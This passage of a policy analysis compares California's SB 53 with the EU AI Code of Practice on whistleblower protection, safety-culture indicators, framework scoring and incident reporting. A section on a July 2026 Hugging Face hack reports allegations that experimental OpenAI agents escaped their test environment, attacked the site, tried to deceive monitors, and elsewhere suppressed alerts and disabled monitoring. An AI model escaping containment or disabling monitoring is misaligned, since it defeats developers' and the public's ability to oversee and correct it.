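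Employees in California can use the tool too, but the Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who use the tool either, because it doesn't cover disclosures to foreign regulators. An evaluator in San Francisco who tells EU regulators about a dangerous model would have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for protection under the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme if the company had misled its shareholders.

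The Code of Practice adds little. Measure 8.3 lists not retaliating against workers and telling them about the whistleblower policy every year only as examples of ways to promote a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could choose other ways.

### Three workers compared

**The safety evaluator** is the best protected in California. She is clearly a covered employee, so she can report both violations and catastrophic dangers. An evaluator with a European contract can report violations of the AI Act. The Directive has no separate category for dangers, but a company that ignores a serious danger will often also breach its duties under Article 55 of the Act. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether those duties cover risks from a model the company uses only internally. SB 53 expressly covers internal use.

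A product engineer outside the safety team has more protection in California than SB 53's definition of "covered employee" suggests. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to certain people inside the company. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the engineer is protected if he reports to one of them that his team launched a product without a test the framework promised. The same complaint is harder to make in Europe, where breaking a framework isn't automatically a violation of the AI Act.

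Suppose instead that the company has kept every promise, but the engineer thinks the product could still help someone build a weapon. California protects him only if he counts as a covered employee. A broad reading of that definition could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects that most people whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but a court may have to decide, so the engineer would have to guess whether he was protected before he reported.

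A contracted tester has almost no protection against the developer in California, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors. The developer could end her contract for reporting a problem. She could argue in court that she is legally an employee, but probably only if she had worked full-time for that one company under a long contract. In Europe, the Directive protects her as long as EU law governs her contract. California's omission matters because AI companies often use contractors to test for dangerous capabilities, so the person who finds the most alarming result may have the least protection for reporting it.

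### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to a December 2025 report in the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed the protection to covered employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties.

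Critics say the resulting protection is an illusion. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem would cause enough damage to qualify. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and let workers report any safety hazard.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies, which also worry about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about unsafe practices that may not break any law. He said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

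SB 53 lets covered employees warn of a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The Public Press therefore overstates its case when it says that employees are mostly protected only after harm has occurred. It relies on the law's list of critical safety incidents, three of which require actual harm, but that list helps define which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they can report.

The critics are right, though, about contractors and the high threshold for a catastrophic risk. New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person, compared with SB 53's threshold of more than 50. And a model that helped hackers shut down a power grid might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however much harm it did, because people would be directing the attack.

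Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is also weaker than it sounds, because a broader definition of who may report would not have given anyone the right to publish company secrets. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and reports to the state are exempt from California's Public Records Act.

### A lawsuit from before the law

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, says that he repeatedly warned managers that the chatbot Grok could help people make bioweapons and that it discriminated by race. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, and the complaint alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him that September, in the week he was due to present his findings to xAI's leaders. The companies did not immediately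 respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

xAI dismissed Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so he is suing under section 1102.5 and other older laws. This means that he has to connect his warnings to suspected violations. The complaint cites laws on weapons information, discrimination and consumer protection, among others. Under SB 53, a safety employee could report the bioweapons danger without finding a law that the company had broken, but would still have to rely on older law for the warnings about racial bias.

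The complaint also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Elon Musk intervened. No court has tested that claim. If it is true, the company's published documents would probably not have revealed the misrepresentation, and an outside evaluator who never received the model could not have found it either.

### What the public will learn

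From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of covered employees' reports. The information must be anonymised and combined, and according to the committee's analysis, the summary won't identify the companies. The statute doesn't require the summary to include how many reports were justified or what happened next. The summary covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will miss concerns that employees raised only inside the company or with federal authorities. It may also miss reports by engineers and other employees who aren't covered.

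Even an accurate count of reports will be hard to interpret. A company with 20 serious problems whose frightened employees report one in ten would produce two reports, the same number as a company with two problems whose employees report both. A low number could also mean that managers fix problems before anyone calls the state, or that employees don't know whether they qualify. A rise could come from more dangerous practices, greater trust in the hotline, or hiring more safety staff.

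Three figures would help to separate these explanations: how many covered employees each company has, how many reports proved justified, and how many reporters tried the internal process first. Frequent internal reports and few reports to the state would be a better sign than no reports through either channel, though they wouldn't prove that the company was fixing the problems. Large developers will have some of these figures because they have to brief their directors every quarter, but SB 53 doesn't require them to publish any.

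## What outsiders can learn about safety culture from these disclosures

SB 53 never mentions culture. The closest provision is the ninth topic that a framework must cover, which AGORA's copy of the statute gives as "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company follows the rest of its framework. A company can satisfy this requirement by describing a safety committee, without discussing whether anyone on it would feel able to oppose a launch.

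Measure 8.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. It lists seven example indicators of a healthy culture.

### Seven signs of a healthy culture

On 28 October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, its digital policy department, on how to read this part of the Code. The study interprets the wording by its ordinary meaning, its purpose and the surrounding law, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for Measure 8.3 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which divides up responsibility for risk, because it finds the need for clarification greatest there. This focus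 is a little surprising because Measure 8.1 already lists arrangements that count as compliance, such as giving the monitoring of risk to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products, while Measure 8.3 has no such list.

The study's method gives a fairly clear reading of Measure 8.3. The ordinary meaning of the words requires a signatory to do something about culture, but the seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so it can choose others. The surrounding text also matters, because Measure 8.2 requires top management to oversee whether risk staff get enough people, money, information and computing power. A company that denied its safety team these resources could hardly claim a healthy culture. Since the purpose is to influence how people behave, a policy that no employee has read shouldn't be enough.

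| Example indicator | What the public sees | What the AI Office sees | What California sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | Leaders' public statements | Internal messages, if it asks | Leaders' public statements |
| 2. Staff can question decisions about risk | The process, if the company describes it | Records of key decisions, if it asks | The process, if the company describes it |
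| 3. Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Perhaps the reporting lines | Who holds each role; pay terms, if it asks | Perhaps the reporting lines |
| 4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to, and understand the framework | Nothing | Results, if a survey exists and it asks | Nothing |
| 5. Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | Nothing about internal reports | Company records, if it asks; reports to its own tool | Only reports that employees send to the state |
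| 6. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy, if it is online | The policy; proof of the reminders, if it asks | The policy, if it is online |
| 7. The company doesn't retaliate against people who report to authorities | Lawsuits | Complaints through its tool | Lawsuits and complaints to the Attorney General |

The AI Office's advantage comes mostly from its power to request information. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management and to show them to the AI Office on request. This record may not have to include staff surveys, but the AI Office can now also demand information under the AI Act itself. California's Attorney General can subpoena similar material, but would first have to open an investigation.

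The first and sixth indicators are the easiest to observe and probably the least informative. A chief executive can praise the framework to staff and still promote the managers who launch fastest. The second and third matter more, because a safety team whose bonuses depend on the launch date will find it hard to ask for a delay. But outsiders are unlikely to learn how bonuses are set. The fifth is as ambiguous as the counts of reports to the state. Retaliation, the seventh, becomes visible only when someone accuses a company of it, as Devin Kim accused xAI. The absence of such lawsuits may mean that a company treats its critics well or that they are too frightened to speak.

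Only the fourth indicator involves asking employees in general what they think, and its results are the least likely to reach outsiders. A signatory can choose not to run a survey. If it does run one, it doesn't have to report bad results to the AI Office unless the Office asks, and it never has to publish them. Surveys can also mislead, because employees who have never raised a concern may overestimate how well their managers would respond to one. Still, asking the same questions every year would at least show whether a company's culture was getting better or worse.

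### Scoring the promises

The companies' frameworks are mostly public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much the frameworks promise. The researchers scored 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs itself. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment.

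Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a failure to adopt known methods, because banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

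Three of the criteria concern culture. For "tone from the top", Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI each got 50%, while Google DeepMind and Meta got 10%. For risk culture in daily work, NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to make risk part of engineers' routine, interview engineering teams and run safety drills. Eight of the twelve companies got 10% or less.

The scores for "speak-up culture" varied most. Anthropic and G42 got 90%, partly for promising anonymous reporting. (The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.) Only Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

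xAI got 75% for speak-up culture on the strength of a few sentences. They promise protection to employees who report that the company isn't following its framework, including to government agencies if there is an imminent threat to public safety. The same framework got 0% for security measures, because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and 16% overall. xAI published it in August 2025. Kim alleges that the company fired him the next month, after he had repeatedly warned managers about Grok. If he is right, xAI treated an internal critic badly within weeks of promising to protect people like him. If he is wrong, the promise may be perfectly good. The score is 75% either way.

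Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a company makes a commitment, not whether it keeps it. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published account of a model's tests and limits), despite having committed to share evaluation results. They think outsiders need independent audits to tell which companies do better than their documents suggest and which do worse.

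The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, rates companies on more than their safety frameworks. The 2025 edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss had 33 indicators in six areas. It rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI's scores put Meta narrowly ahead, at 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes firmer written commitments, while broader ratings also count things like published safety research and model cards.

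SB 53 required none of the evidence in that edition, because the law took effect only in January 2026. An index compiled now could draw on the frameworks and transparency reports that the law requires. Safety research remains voluntary. The EU's Model Reports would be a richer source than any of these, but they go to the AI Office.

### Inferring culture from documents

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. The law bans materially false or misleading statements, which should make companies' disclosures more reliable than ordinary publicity. This is probably true of claims that someone can check, such as how many weeks testers had, but much less so of claims about culture. xAI wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security", and a prosecutor could not easily prove otherwise.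 The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect executives who are sincerely wrong about their own company's culture.

Revisions are better evidence, because they show how a company acts when a promise becomes inconvenient. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific danger thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. In August it published the final framework without them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that a company may weaken its text while improving its practice, but the order of events makes it look as though xAI changed its framework to suit Grok 4.

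In February 2026, Anthropic also weakened its framework by removing its promise to pause development even if competitors didn't. But it published its reasons at length, so outsiders could at least argue with them. SB 53 now requires a justification for any material change, which should make cases like xAI's easier to judge.

Comparing companies helps show what each has left out. If Anthropic can give up non-disparagement agreements that silence safety critics, its competitors need a good reason not to. Rankings are less trustworthy. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers consider leaders in AI capabilities. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or, as the researchers also suggest, a company with weaker models may be able to promise more because nobody is pressing it to keep its promises.

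Sceptics point out that companies choose what to write, though they have less freedom in Europe than in California because the AI Office can dispute a signatory's choices. What a company leaves out can also be informative. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal auditing of AI risk, and a company with a strong audit team would normally want to mention it, unless it feared legal liability.

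A related objection is that disclosure rewards skilful drafting. xAI's speak-up score supports this, but SB 53 may now give drafters a reason to promise less. A large developer that promises in its framework not to retaliate can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise, compared with $10,000 under the law's whistleblower chapter. (A court might have to decide whether such a promise is part of the framework that the law enforces.) A cautious lawyer could therefore advise leaving the promise out, which would lower the company's speak-up score even though it treated its staff no differently.

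### The Hugging Face hack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of what these rules make public. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. They ran on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released, so the company probably didn't have to publish a transparency report on them.

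The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If the allegations are true, people who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have overestimated its safety practices.

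SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said a rogue AI hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

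The statute's definition makes the state's position understandable. An incident can qualify without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Boone reports that the state now accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors, but such deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A hack can reveal a lot about how a company handles danger without putting dozens of people or $1 billion at risk.

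The Code has a lower threshold and a shorter deadline:

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack involving a model | Reportable only if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident | Within 5 days |
| Other deadlines | 15 days for any critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
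| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES, or another authority in an emergency | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Under the Code, the deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company's final report must include a root cause analysis, which is the part most likely to reveal something about its safety culture. But the required analysis focuses on the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, so a company could complete it without explaining why managers had accepted a weak test environment.

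The five-day deadline seems to have applied to OpenAI, which has signed the Code, because the Code's incident rules cover a model's entire life. However, the AI Act's research exemption may prevent the Commission from punishing a late report. OpenAI announced the hack on 21 July. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reports. OpenAI may still have met the deadline, because it could have told the AI Office in confidence without Parliament knowing. But lawmakers and the public learned of the hack from OpenAI's announcement, which the company may have had little choice but to publish because Hugging Face already knew.

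A coalition of 15 states then had to demand more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California doesn't list SB 53 among the grounds on the front of its November complaint, but Attorney General Bonta made culture central to his case. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, he blamed the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is a plaintiff's accusation, not a finding. Bonta also had a subpoena, which ordinary readers of a framework don't have.

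Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone notes that Bonta cites both. A willingness to publish bad news is one of the better signs of a healthy safety culture, but publishing it also helps the state to sue, which gives companies a reason to disclose less.

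### What employees think

Neither California nor the EU requires companies to publish what their employees think, so outsiders may depend on what employees tell journalists. For example, a newspaper might report that many people at a large developer consider its newest model too dangerous to release.

A news report that "many" employees at a company are worried about risk would be imperfect evidence of its safety culture, because "many" is imprecise and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. It would also be ambiguous. Employees who go to the press may have given up on internal channels, and SB 53 doesn't clearly protect them when they do. But they might equally work at a company where staff argue openly about risk, which the Code's second indicator is meant to encourage.

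An anonymous survey could show how common such doubts are. The survey described in Measure 8.3 covers whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and a company could add a question about whether they think its next model is safe to release. If every large developer had to publish the answers, outsiders could compare companies on more than the wording of their frameworks. Companies would object that plaintiffs would quote the results against them, which is a reasonable fear after California's suit.
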